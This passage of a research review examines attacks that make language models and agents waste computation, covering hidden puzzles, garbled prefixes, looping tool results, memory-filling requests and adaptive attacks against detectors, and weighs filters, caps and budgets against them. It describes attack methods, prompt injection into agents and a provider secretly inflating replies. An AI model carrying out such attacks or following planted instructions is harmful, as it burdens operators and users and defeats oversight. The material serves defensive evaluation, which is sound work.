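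|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | General | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Filter | General | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Filter | Tied to the page | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | General | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | Tied to the page | 820 | 40% | 100% |

The filter failed badly against the general passage. Reasoning stayed almost as long as without the filter, and the answers were entirely about the puzzle. The planted text includes a claim that the puzzle is essential to the user's question, which probably led the filter to keep the puzzle and discard the story.

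Kumar and colleagues wove the tied puzzle into important information so that a filter could not remove the puzzle without damaging the information. The filter brought reasoning back to normal but also removed facts that the model needed. The resulting accuracy was 40% according to their text but 30% according to their table.

Paraphrasing worked better than the paper's description of the defences as "largely ineffective" suggests. It reduced reasoning under the general attack from 3,710 tokens to 250, which is less than the model used without an attack. Under the tied attack, the model still used about 1.5 times the normal amount with paraphrasing. The table has no undefended result for that attack, so it doesn't show how much paraphrasing helped.

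The accuracy figures are too rough to show how much either defence harms the model's answers. They are all multiples of 10, which suggests the test used around ten questions, so a ten-point difference may come from a single answer. Accuracy even rose from 60% to 100% when the model was attacked with no defence in place. The team also didn't report results for filtering or paraphrasing clean documents, so we don't know how much the defences harm users when there is no attack.

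Paraphrasing every document also takes a lot of computation. Documents in this dataset had roughly 1,000 tokens each, and paraphrasing saved about 3,460 reasoning tokens per general attack. If both models cost the same per token, the defence would save money only if more than about three in ten documents contained a puzzle. A smaller paraphraser would lower that threshold.

Signs of an attack may be easier to find in the model's reasoning than in the document. In one successful attack, the model explicitly planned in its reasoning to slip a word into the answer without mentioning the puzzle. In a failed attempt, it described the task as inappropriate and a possible manipulation. Kumar and colleagues suggest having a small model scan the reasoning for such signs, but they did not test this. Some providers hide the reasoning from their customers, in which case only the provider could run the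 scan.

### A garbled request with a fluent reply

Chatter Attack puts a prefix of about 20 garbled tokens in front of an honest question. The prefix makes a reasoning model start its reply with a phrase that expresses doubt, and the model then keeps reconsidering its work. Miao and colleagues used the attack on school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The version that uses the model's weights raised the average output from 424 tokens to 13,346, and a black-box version raised it to 7,847.

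The team then simulated a service for 3,000 seconds, with a new request every two to four seconds. Attacks made up 10% of the traffic and came from 20 accounts, while 200 honest accounts sent light requests. The team used the black-box version of the attack and did not adapt it to the detectors.

| Condition | Requests running at once | Wait for first token |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 ms |
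| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 ms |
| Perplexity filter on requests | 11.0 | 38.8 ms |
| Loop detector on replies | 9.1 | 39.6 ms |
| Judge looking for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 ms |

The perplexity filter removed about 42% of the extra running requests, a modest result against a prefix that looks like nonsense. This is possibly because the filter scored the whole prompt, including the honest question. Miao and colleagues did not report testing a windowed filter.

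The loop detector flagged replies that had many repeated four-token sequences or compressed unusually well. It caught fewer than 5% of attacks, because the model kept restating its reasoning in different words. It raised only ten alarms and led to three temporary bans.

Three ten-minute bans would remove only about 3% of the time available to the attackers' 20 accounts, so it is odd that the number of running requests nearly halved. The simulation may vary a lot from run to run, and the paper gives no margin of error for the results. The results for the perplexity filter should be treated with the same caution.

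The third detector used a language model to judge whether each finished chain of reasoning was excessive. It missed up to 65.6% of attacks, yet it reduced the load the most. A weak detector can still be useful if its flags accumulate, and the service banned an account for ten minutes after three flagged replies. If the detector catches 34.4% of attacks, an account that sends ten has a 73% chance of being flagged at least three times.

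False alarms accumulate the same way. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest replies, someone who makes 100 requests a day has about an 8% chance of being banned that day, assuming flags don't expire. Miao and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for any of the three detectors.

The two detectors that read replies also identified attacks late, after the model had already generated 10,000 to 15,000 tokens on average. In the same simulation, an output cap of 8,192 tokens also reduced the number of running requests to 6.2, without classifying anything.

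PD³F did much worse against Chatter Attack than in its own tests. It cut the average output on mathematics problems from 13,346 tokens to 6,698, still about 16 times the normal length. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because PD³F relies on a user's history and a benchmark run may provide little of it. But the result shows that near-perfect detection of three older attacks doesn't guarantee protection against a new one.

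### Honest requests that look the same

An operator can learn little from a reply's length without knowing how long the reply should have been. Miao and colleagues measured this on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model than the one in their simulation.

| Task | Honest tokens | Tokens under attack |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 240 | 2,860 |
| Professional work tasks | 1,888 | 5,703 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 3,267 | 10,577 |
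| Technical work in a computer terminal | 5,980 | 15,316 |

An honest terminal task used about twice as many tokens as an attack on a school mathematics problem. A threshold of 2,500 tokens would catch the average mathematics attack, but it would also flag the average honest exam question and terminal task. A detector could set a different threshold for each kind of task, but then it would have to estimate the difficulty of a request before knowing the length of the answer.

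The normal reply length also depends on the model. On one set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, replies to honest requests averaged 113 tokens from gpt-oss-20b and 3,956 from QwQ-32B. Chatter Attack raised the gpt-oss-20b average to 911, which is still less than a quarter of QwQ-32B's normal length, so a length threshold taken from one model could be useless on another.

How hard a request is for people is also a poor guide to how much reasoning a model will do. Kumar and colleagues' Sudoku puzzles triggered about 14 times as much reasoning as their questions on quantum physics. Someone who pastes in a Sudoku for fun may use more computation than many attackers.

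The same problem can appear in an honest request or an attack. A student might ask for help with a Markov decision process, a problem about making a series of choices under uncertainty. The OverThink attack hides such problems in web pages. The judge in *ReasoningBomb* accepts legitimate mathematics, so it would accept the student's request but might also accept the hidden problem. To tell the two cases apart, a detector needs to know where the text came from and whether the user wants the problem solved.

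Questions with a missing premise are even harder to tell apart, because an attacker can deliberately send exactly the same words that an honest user sends by mistake. For example, a user might ask how long a 300-kilometre train journey will take but forget to give the speed. A reasoning model may try one assumption after another instead of pointing out the gap. Questions like this often caused loops in the RADAR experiments.

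No detector can tell an attacker's message from an honest user's identical one from the text alone. Here the distinction is unnecessary, because a short reply asking for the missing speed would suit both senders. Teaching the model to ask for missing information would therefore stop the attack and help honest users.

An attacker may be easier to spot while searching for an attack prompt than while using one. Kumar and colleagues point out that ThinkTrap and ReasoningBomb need repeated queries to the target, which leave a pattern an operator could detect. But the pattern may be brief, since ThinkTrap's shortest searches used only about as many tokens as 25 ordinary replies. An attacker could also run the search on a different model.

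### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. In a million requests, it catches 990 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 9,990 honest requests, so only about 9% of the flagged requests are hostile.

In general, the hostile share of flagged requests is

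$$\frac{rd}{rd + (1-r)f}$$

where $r$ is the share of all requests that are hostile, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false positive rate. The table applies this to the same detector with different amounts of hostile traffic. The last column assumes 400 tokens for an honest reply and 4,096 for an attack.

| Hostile requests | Flagged requests that are hostile | Extra tokens due to attacks |
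|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 92% |

Published tests use a far higher share of hostile traffic than most services are likely to see on a normal day. Attacks made up 10% of requests in Miao and colleagues' simulation, and two of the twelve users in PD³F's main tests were attackers. A detector whose alarms are nearly always correct in those conditions could raise mostly false alarms on a service that is rarely attacked.

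When attacks are rare, the screen flags mostly honest users, but the last column shows that there is also little waste to prevent, which makes the false flags a weaker argument against screening. At one attack in 1,000, the operator would refuse 1% of honest requests to avoid less than a 1% increase in generated tokens. At one in ten, the attacks nearly double the total, and most of the flags are correct. It would make sense to leave the screen off, or let it record without blocking, until the load rises.

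A stronger attack, the white-box Chatter Attack, would increase total output by about 30% if it made up one in every 100 requests, based on the lengths that Miao and colleagues measured on school mathematics. They also saw response times fluctuate when only 1% of requests were attacks, although their service ran on a single graphics processor.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the operator responds. Refusing an honest request denies the user the whole answer, while lowering the output cap doesn't affect a user whose answer would have been short anyway. A detector too unreliable for blocking requests may therefore still be good enough for deciding which ones to cap.

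### Tests that would settle it

Researchers need a shared collection of honest requests. Each team now chooses its own, from PD³F's benchmark questions to the machine-translated instructions in the Engorgio test. A useful collection would include requests for long reports, hard puzzles, questions with missing facts, pasted documents, code and several languages.

A test of a detector should include fluent attacks, each paired with an honest request for a similar amount of work. For example, an assignment generated by AutoDoS could be paired with a student's request for a complete study guide. If the detector flags both, it is detecting requests for long output rather than attacks.

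Researchers should report detection rates at the same false positive rates, such as 0.1% and 1%, along with how many tokens the model had generated before each alarm. Measuring such low false positive rates takes more honest requests than most studies have used. PD³F's main load tests had 50. A detector that raised no false alarms on 50 requests could still have a true false positive rate of nearly 6%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a false alarm.

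A detector that caught most fluent attacks while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest requests, including long assignments and hard problems, would make a strong case for screening. If including those requests sharply reduced the share of attacks caught at the same false-positive rate, operators would have to rely mainly on limits that apply to everyone.

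## Can limits contain the damage without harming honest use?

A uniform limit on output length also restricts honest users who need long answers. Critics say this harm will grow as models take on longer work, and some add that long replies aren't the main cause of slowdowns on a shared server. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes both criticisms, although some of its own measurements support limits. Advocates of limits answer that an operator can set different ones for different tasks and customers.

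### Long replies on a shared server

Modern serving software processes many requests at once. With continuous batching, the server generates the next token for every request in the batch, and when a reply ends, a waiting request takes its place. A very long reply occupies one place in the batch but doesn't stop the shorter replies from finishing.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a server running the model Qwen3-8B with a batch size of 16. They made 50% to 75% of the requests LoopLLM attacks, yet honest users waited only about 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7% longer. Their analysis gives a bound on the average extra wait that one attack request causes:

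$$\Delta W \le \frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

Here $T_{\text{prefill}}$ is the time the server takes to read the attack message and $B$ is the batch size. If reading takes 100 milliseconds, the extra wait is at most about 6 milliseconds. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the reply, but it holds only while the server has free places and enough memory.

Their own attack, Fill and Squeeze, uses long replies to fill the memory that holds intermediate results for all running requests. Under the default policy of vLLM, a widely used serving program, a waiting request that doesn't fit then blocks every request behind it, including those that would fit. The attacker keeps the memory near its limit with smaller requests, so the server repeatedly interrupts replies in progress and has to recompute them later.

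The table shows how many seconds, on average, honest users waited for their first token on vLLM. ExtendAttack is an older attack that makes a model work through many small decoding steps before it answers. The last column uses the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
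| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

On Qwen and Gemma, Fill and Squeeze did far more damage than the older attacks. But the table doesn't fit the paper's claim that those older attacks are "largely ineffective" against modern servers. LoopLLM made honest users of Qwen wait 12 times as long, though the same model had shown almost no delay in the first test. The server interrupted replies 1,104 times during that attack, so the memory had evidently filled up. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone caused longer waits than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze.

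The older attacks were even more effective on SGLang, another serving program. With Gemma, they made honest users wait between 175 and 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. A lower output cap would relieve the queue before the model wrote anything, because SGLang reserves memory for up to 4,096 tokens of future output when it admits each request. With room for 100,000 tokens, and ignoring the inputs, it could admit 24 requests at that maximum, or 166 if the operator capped replies at 600 tokens.

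Long replies matter mainly because they fill memory, and a cap on length limits how much each reply can fill. Wang and colleagues concede in their discussion of defences that hard output caps prevent the memory use that the attack needs.

### Llama 3.1 and the case against hard limits

Llama 3.1 was the exception in the table. No attack made its users wait longer for a first token, and Fill and Squeeze cost the attacker $3.73, compared with $0.75 on Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to end replies early and its maximum context length of 8,192 tokens, which covers the prompt and reply together.

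The protection was only partial. Under Fill and Squeeze, the average time per token rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds, so a 400-token reply would take 22 seconds instead of 13. A user would notice this slowdown, though Wang and colleagues call it minimal.

The result is also weak evidence about limits in general, because Llama differs from the other models in more than its limit. Meta built Llama 3.1 to handle up to 128,000 tokens, so the 8,192-token limit was presumably a server setting that the team could have varied. Testing several limits on one model would have shown how much of the protection came from the limit, but the team did not do this.

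Wang and colleagues reject hard limits as a lasting defence. Developers are extending models to a million tokens or more so that they can search large document collections and analyse whole code repositories, and a strict limit would make the models less useful for that work.

A long input doesn't always require a long output. A developer who asks which function in a 500,000-token repository causes a bug needs a very high input limit, but the answer may take only 300 tokens. An output cap of 2,000 tokens wouldn't affect that answer, but it would cut off the response if the developer asked the model to rewrite the repository.

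### Different limits for different work

A single cap has to suit the longest legitimate task. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Miao and colleagues measured an average of 240 tokens for honest school mathematics and 5,980 for honest work in a computer terminal. A cap of three times the terminal average would be 17,940 tokens, which would let an attacker inflate a mathematics reply to 75 times its average length. A separate mathematics cap of 720 tokens would limit the reply to three times its average length.

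Per-task limits would cut Chatter Attack's average mathematics reply from 2,860 tokens to 720, but its average terminal reply, at 15,316 tokens, would fit under the terminal limit. Such limits help most where honest replies are short and similar in length, and they leave long, open-ended work exposed.

The operator also has to know which task a request belongs to. A company that sells only a mathematics tutor already knows, but the operator of a general assistant has to guess, and an attacker can disguise a mathematics question as terminal work to get the higher cap.

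Per-customer limits have some experimental support. PD³F's user-specific limits formed part of a system that raised benign throughput under attack, although its formulas give a new account the full limit. Wang and colleagues suggest capping the memory each customer can occupy, so that no single customer can fill the server. They think this would work if the provider enforces the cap per paying entity rather than per account, but they did not measure it. They also suggest, again without measurements, that the server skip a waiting request that doesn't fit and admit a smaller one behind it, but this could leave honest users with long documents waiting indefinitely.

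Miao and colleagues' simulation is still the most direct measurement of a cap, but its honest users sent only light requests, so it provides little evidence of how the cap would affect people who need long answers. Gu and colleagues favour work budgets but warn that these budgets reduce usefulness and fairness. For example, a company with a large contract may get a generous limit while a student on a free account has an essay cut off halfway.

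### Many calls, one task

A cap on each reply doesn't bound a conversation. Suppose every reply is limited to 600 tokens and someone sends 50 messages of 50 tokens. The model can write at most 30,000 tokens. But each turn also includes everything said before, so if the server processes the whole conversation afresh each time, it reads

$$\sum_{k=1}^{50}\left[50 + 650(k-1)\right] = 798{,}750 \text{ tokens}$$

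If reading a token takes a fifth as much compute as writing one, the conversation's total reading still takes more than five times as much compute as its writing. Servers can avoid much of this work by keeping earlier results in memory, but that uses up the memory that Fill and Squeeze attacks. A conversation's budget therefore needs to count input as well as output.

The gap is wider for agents, which make many calls on their own. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use outside tools, such as a currency converter or a search service. They altered the text a tool sends back so that the agent kept calling the tool and writing long messages to it before getting the normal result. The user asked an ordinary question and usually got a correct answer.

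The tests covered six open models and two collections of tool-use tasks. Honest tasks took an average of 87 to 1,298 output tokens, depending on the model and the collection. Under attack, the averages were between 57,255 and 90,298, even though the attack stayed within the cap of 16,384 tokens per call.

The headline 658-fold increase in cost is a ratio of output tokens, and it is again large in large part because the baseline is small. It comes from Mistral Large, which used the fewest tokens under attack but normally needed only 87. Seed-32B used more tokens under attack, but its increase was only 65.5-fold.

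Zhou and colleagues also ran a fixed workload of honest requests on the same server during the attack, and its speed fell by about half on average. With Seed on one collection, it dropped from 4,001 to 1,417 tokens a second. The attack filled between 35% and 74% of the memory for intermediate results, compared with less than 1% normally, so other users' requests slowed down well before the memory ran out.

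A budget per task closes the gap that a cap per call leaves open. If an agent makes $n$ calls, call $i$ generates $N_i$ tokens, each call has a cap of $M$, and the whole task has a budget of $K$, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i \le \min(nM, K)$$

With $K$ at 4,000, the agent can generate at most 4,000 tokens across all its calls. The table applies that budget to the two examples.

| Model | Honest task | Attack, cap per call only | Attack, budget of 4,000 | Factor, before and after |
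|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 4,000 | 658 → 46 |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 4,000 | 65.5 → 3.1 |

A 4,000-token budget would cut the cost of the attack on Mistral from 57 cents per task to 4, at $10 per million output tokens. But the hostile tool returns its result only at the end, so a task that runs out of budget may end without an answer. An operator could pause the task at the budget and ask the user whether to continue, which would also help an honest user with an unusually long task. The budget also has to cover retries and any other agents that the first one starts, or each of those would get another 4,000 tokens.

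Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tokens per session and on the number of tool calls. They report that these limits bounded the worst case but did not reliably stop the attack, because it used as much as they allowed. The study counts an attack as successful if the agent made long, repeated calls and still finished the task, so measured success can stay high even when a limit has removed most of the cost. Bounding the worst case is a good result for an operator who wants to control the bill, especially since the two safety judges tested, which read the agent's whole record of actions, flagged fewer than 3% of these attacks.

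A 4,000-token budget would be far too low for the terminal tasks that Miao and colleagues measured. Zhou and colleagues measured honest use on tasks that needed one tool and one question, in a simulated system with placeholder results, so their token counts are a poor basis for budgeting for agents that work for hours.

### Reasoning as a defence

Limiting reasoning tokens may also make a model more vulnerable to other attacks, because longer reasoning can help it resist them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied this with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer, without training them on the attacks, and measured how often the attacks succeeded.

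Longer reasoning helped most when the right behaviour was clear. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked passage that told them to give a wrong answer. The attack's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. On some tasks it rose first, apparently because a model with very little reasoning couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

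Forty human testers found o1-preview harder to break at higher reasoning levels. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five levels and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. When the team retried prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Longer reasoning did little to stop models from giving out potentially harmful information when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could reword a request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule, and thinking longer about an unclear rule didn't settle what it meant.

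Zaremba and colleagues also describe attacks that target a model's reasoning. "Think less" prompts shorten it, which made o1-mini easier to manipulate but had less effect on o1-preview. Operators can watch for unusually short reasoning. "Nerd sniping" draws the model into long, unproductive reasoning. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case. This doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the failures, because hard cases might cause both long reasoning and mistakes. But it suggests that cutting off the longest runs might lose little protection.

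*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of this work on 12 open models, using a method close to a real reasoning budget. When a model reached its budget, the software ended the reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If the model started to finish sooner, the software prompted it to continue.

As the token budget rose from 100 to 16,000, the share of planted instructions that the model QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and how often it protected a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Its refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. A 100-token budget is much tighter than an operator would need to prevent inflation, so a more generous limit would reduce the model's resistance to attacks by less than these figures suggest.

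The benefit can reverse if outsiders can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted how often it contained something the attacker wanted, even if the final answer didn't. For one 14-billion-parameter model, resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget increased. If every token carried the same small risk $p$ of revealing a secret, the chance of a leak in $L$ tokens would be

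$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 10% after 1,000 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In this setting, a tight token limit reduces the risk to the secret as well as the load on the server.

The gains also depend on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that were already robust, and suggests training on attacked data first. An operator with a fragile model may therefore lose little protection by limiting its reasoning.

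These findings conflict most with reasoning budgets when an attacker tries both to waste tokens and to hijack the agent. Suppose an agent has 1,500 reasoning tokens, and a web page contains both a decoy puzzle and an instruction to forward the user's email. If the puzzle uses 1,400 tokens, the agent has 100 left to notice that the instruction didn't come from the user. The budget limits token use but may make the hijacking, which is the more serious attack, easier.

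What the software does when the budget runs out matters as much as the size of the budget. For a trivia question, it can ask the model to answer immediately. An agent that can send email or spend money should stop without acting, or get a larger budget before it acts. Zaremba and colleagues note that developers can use more reasoning where the stakes are high, which fits with setting budgets by task.

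### When the provider gains from length

The operators discussed so far wanted shorter replies, but a provider that charges by the token can profit from longer ones. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how a dishonest provider could lengthen replies without changing the advertised model's name or miscounting its tokens. They tested five methods, ranging from a hidden instruction to extra training of the model. Every method made the average reply more than 10 times as long on all four open models tested, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points.

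At $10 per million output tokens, a 300-token reply costs 0.3 cents and a 3,000-token reply costs 3 cents. The customer can't easily tell that the shorter reply was available. A cap set by the provider offers little protection, because the provider has a reason to set it high. A customer who sets a cap of 600 tokens pays at most twice as much as for the 300-token reply, but may get an answer that is cut off.

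Chen and colleagues designed an audit that needs only ordinary access to the service. The auditor sends a question, then separately sends it again with an added prompt for a longer answer. An honest service's reply might grow from 300 tokens to 2,400. If a service has already lengthened its replies, the increase might be only from 3,000 to 3,300, because its chance of stopping at each step is already so low that the added prompt has little effect. Consistently small increases across many questions are evidence of inflation.

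The audit had an average false positive rate below 2% on the four open models. Its detection performance is less clear, because the abstract gives 85.1% as the detection rate while the introduction gives the same number for a different score. The audit flagged 7 of 15 commercial services.

At a false positive rate of 2%, 15 honest services would produce an average of 0.3 false alarms, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 7. But the team measured that rate on models whose settings it controlled, and commercial services may differ in ways that affect the result. Chen and colleagues also count any undisclosed change that lengthens billed output, even one meant to improve the answers, so the 7 flagged services may include some that only tell their models to be thorough.

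The audit covers only tokens that the customer can see. A provider that bills for hidden reasoning could inflate the reasoning instead. Showing it would let customers check what they paid for, but would also expose the secrets that Wu and colleagues found in it.

### What to measure at each cap

Much of this dispute continues because no study described above varies the cap on one model and measures both the damage from attacks and the harm to honest work. A useful test would keep the model, hardware and traffic fixed and try output caps from a few hundred tokens to the system's maximum. At each cap $L$, researchers could report

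$$U(L) = R(L)\,s(L)$$

where $R(L)$ is benign throughput and $s(L)$ is the share of completed honest requests that gave users what they needed.

Suppose that, during an attack, a server with a cap of 8,192 tokens completes 20 honest requests a minute and 80% of the replies are good enough, which gives 16 useful answers. A cap of 2,000 tokens gives about 25 (72% of 35 replies), and a cap of 500 gives 13.5 (30% of 45), so the middle cap is best. When traffic is light enough for the server to complete every request at any cap, the highest cap is best because it has the largest share of good replies. In this example, the operator should lower the cap only when the server is under strain.

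An average success rate can hide harm to the users critics worry about. If 5% of users need long reports and a cap ruins all those reports, overall success falls by at most five percentage points. Researchers should therefore give separate results for short questions, long reports, coding and agent tasks, and include the longest waits. For agents, they should compare a cap on each call with a budget for the whole task, and count a task as successful only if the agent finished it correctly.

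Tests of reasoning budgets should include planted instructions as well as inflated reasoning. A budget of 1,500 tokens might double throughput and leave resistance to those instructions unchanged, or it might make an agent much easier to hijack. The operator needs the results of both tests to choose a budget.

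## Do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Most tests of these defences use fixed attacks. Sceptics argue that a good result shows only that those attacks fail. An attacker blocked by a filter will try a different message, and these tests don't measure how hard it is to find one that works.

### A search with one extra condition

Suppose a detector gives each request $x$ a score $s(x)$ and blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An attacker who knows the detector has to solve

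$$\max_{x}\; N(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x) \le \tau$$

where $N(x)$ is the number of tokens in the reply. The attack can succeed whenever at least one request that the detector accepts has a very long reply. Blocking every known attack doesn't rule that out, because the people who designed those attacks weren't trying to meet the condition.

The table gives a made-up example with a threshold of 100.

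| Request | Detector score | Reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| B | 400 | 6,000 |
| C | 90 | 3,000 |
| An ordinary question | 20 | 400 |

This detector would have a perfect detection rate in a test that used only request A. An attacker who knew the threshold would send C and get a reply 7.5 times the ordinary length. The detector would still help, because without it the attacker could get 8,000 tokens instead of 3,000. To measure that benefit, evaluators have to search for C, which they don't do when they test only fixed attacks.

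An attacker hardly needs to search for an input that triggers a long reply on a service that writes long reports, because the service has to accept requests for them. A filter on requests therefore can't reduce the maximum reply length below the longest reply that honest users are supposed to get.

DGSlow already runs a search with conditions. Li and colleagues define the ideal attack message as

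$$\hat{x}^{*} = \arg\min_{\hat{x}}\; M(\hat{y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, \hat{x}) > \varepsilon$$

where $M(\hat{y})$ is the quality of the reply, $\rho(x, \hat{x})$ measures how close the altered message is in meaning to the original, and $\varepsilon$ is the required closeness. They added the condition to keep the perturbation small, not to get past a filter. But the search discards candidates with extra grammar errors or too much change in meaning, and a filter might look for those same signs. An operator who installed a grammar checker would find little wrong with the messages that remain. The operator couldn't check for a change in meaning at all, because only the attacker has the original message.

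Closeness also helps to steer the search, through the penalty

$$\max\left(0,\; \varepsilon - \rho(x, \hat{x})\right)$$

The penalty is zero while the message is close enough to the original and grows as it drifts away. The equivalent for a detector would be $\max(0,\, s(\hat{x}) - \tau)$, where $s(\hat{x})$ is the detector's score for the altered message and $\tau$ is the threshold above which it flags a message. An attacker who can calculate how the score depends on the wording can use this penalty to choose edits. An attacker who sees only whether the service accepted a message can still discard the rejected ones, but will need more attempts.

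Li and colleagues use "adaptive search" to mean a rule for switching between greedy and random selection as the search goes on. The term could be mistaken for adapting to a defence, but their experiments didn't include one.

The same defence could look strong or useless depending on how many queries the researchers allow the attacker. Li and colleagues allowed every attack 2,000. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 both passes a detector and draws a very long reply. An attacker who tries candidates at random has an 18% chance of finding one within 2,000 queries and a 99% chance within 50,000.

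### Putting the defence inside the search

Rewriting and randomness fit into the same framework. If $r_\omega$ is a rewriter whose random choices are $\omega$, and the service runs several detectors, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[N(r_\omega(x))\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_j(x) \le \tau_j \;\text{ for every detector } j$$

If the defence rewrites requests before the model sees them, the attacker judges each candidate by the model's reply to the rewritten version. This is harder than attacking the model directly, because the rewriter can turn many different requests into the same text, but Jain and colleagues' attack on a paraphraser suggests it is possible. Some rewriters, such as a spelling corrector with fixed rules, have no useful gradient, but the attacker can use a smooth approximation of the corrector to choose the next change and run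 the candidates through the real one.

Randomness stops the attacker from relying on one exact outcome, but the attacker can average each candidate message's results over many random draws and keep the messages that usually work. With 20 draws per candidate, the search takes about 20 times as many queries. That may deter an attacker with little money, but the defence fails if some message works on most draws and the attacker can afford the queries needed to find it.

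Varying the randomness of the model's own token choices gives a rough idea of the effect. Miao and colleagues tested Chatter Attack on school mathematics at several sampling temperatures. The average reply was 13,346 tokens at their usual setting of 0.6 and 8,356 at 1.0, where the model chooses more randomly. Replies at 1.0 were more than a third shorter, but still about 20 times the normal 424 tokens.

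An attacker needs the model's weights to plan around a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and can use them to manipulate some of that activity. Chatter Attack already steers the model's attention by making later parts of the reasoning attend to a doubtful phrase near the start of the reply. When Miao and colleagues removed that part of the attack's objective, the average reply length fell to 9,546 tokens.

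Restricting an attacker can weaken the attack. Chatter Attack normally adds 20 tokens to the user's question. When it added only 15, the average reply was about 28% shorter, at 9,555 tokens. A detector that forced the attacker to write fluent text would be a different kind of restriction, and Miao and colleagues did not measure how much it would weaken the attack.

### The record on images and harmful content

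Security researchers have repeatedly designed new attacks against published defences. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, seven of which relied on making the model's gradients hard for an attacker to use.

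Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The developers of those defences had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which suggests that a team's attempts to break its own defence can be too weak.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to language models, testing 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which hostile text contains instructions to the model that its user didn't intend. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

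| Study | Defences examined | Result of adaptive attacks | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | Defeated all 10 | Wrong image labels |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | Defeated 6 completely and 1 partly | Wrong image labels |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | Defeated all 13 | Mainly wrong image labels |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | Succeeded more than 90% of the time against most | Harmful content or hijacked instructions |

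None of these studies tried to make replies longer. We also can't infer from the counts what share of all defences would fail, because each team chose which ones to examine. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs partly for their teaching value. Even so, the defences did poorly, and they included detectors, rewriting and randomness, the same broad ideas people now propose against length inflation.

Inflating a reply's length is in one respect easier than getting a model to answer a harmful request, because the attacker can measure progress from any reply. If a change to the input adds 50 tokens, the attacker knows it helped, whereas a refusal may not show how close the attempt came to succeeding.

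A successful length-inflation attack is worth much less to an attacker than a successful jailbreak. One jailbreak can produce dangerous instructions, while a 4,096-token reply costs about four cents at $10 per million tokens. Someone who wants to run up a large bill has to succeed thousands of times, so a defence that stops half the attempts saves about half the money. Stopping half of all jailbreak attempts may achieve very little, because the attacker can try again.

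### Twelve ways to clean an image

The best evidence on attacks that waste computation and adapt to the defence also comes from images. It concerns GateDrain, which pushes images from a small model on the user's device to a larger one in the cloud. Gu and colleagues tested twelve ways to clean the image first, using methods such as JPEG compression, median filtering, added noise and random resizing.

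The researchers adapted the attack to these cleaners with the two techniques described above. They replaced steps that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation, and they averaged over random draws. The adapted attacks defeated all twelve cleaners, and at least 99.8% of the attacked images still went to the cloud.

That contradicts a conjecture by DefQ's developers that image processing like theirs would survive adaptive attacks. DefQ compresses images inside the camera to protect classifiers that can stop early on easy images. Against a fixed attack that forces these classifiers to keep going, it brought the share of early exits back above 85%. Gu and colleagues don't list DefQ among their cleaners, so the result doesn't show how well DefQ itself would do against an adaptive attack.

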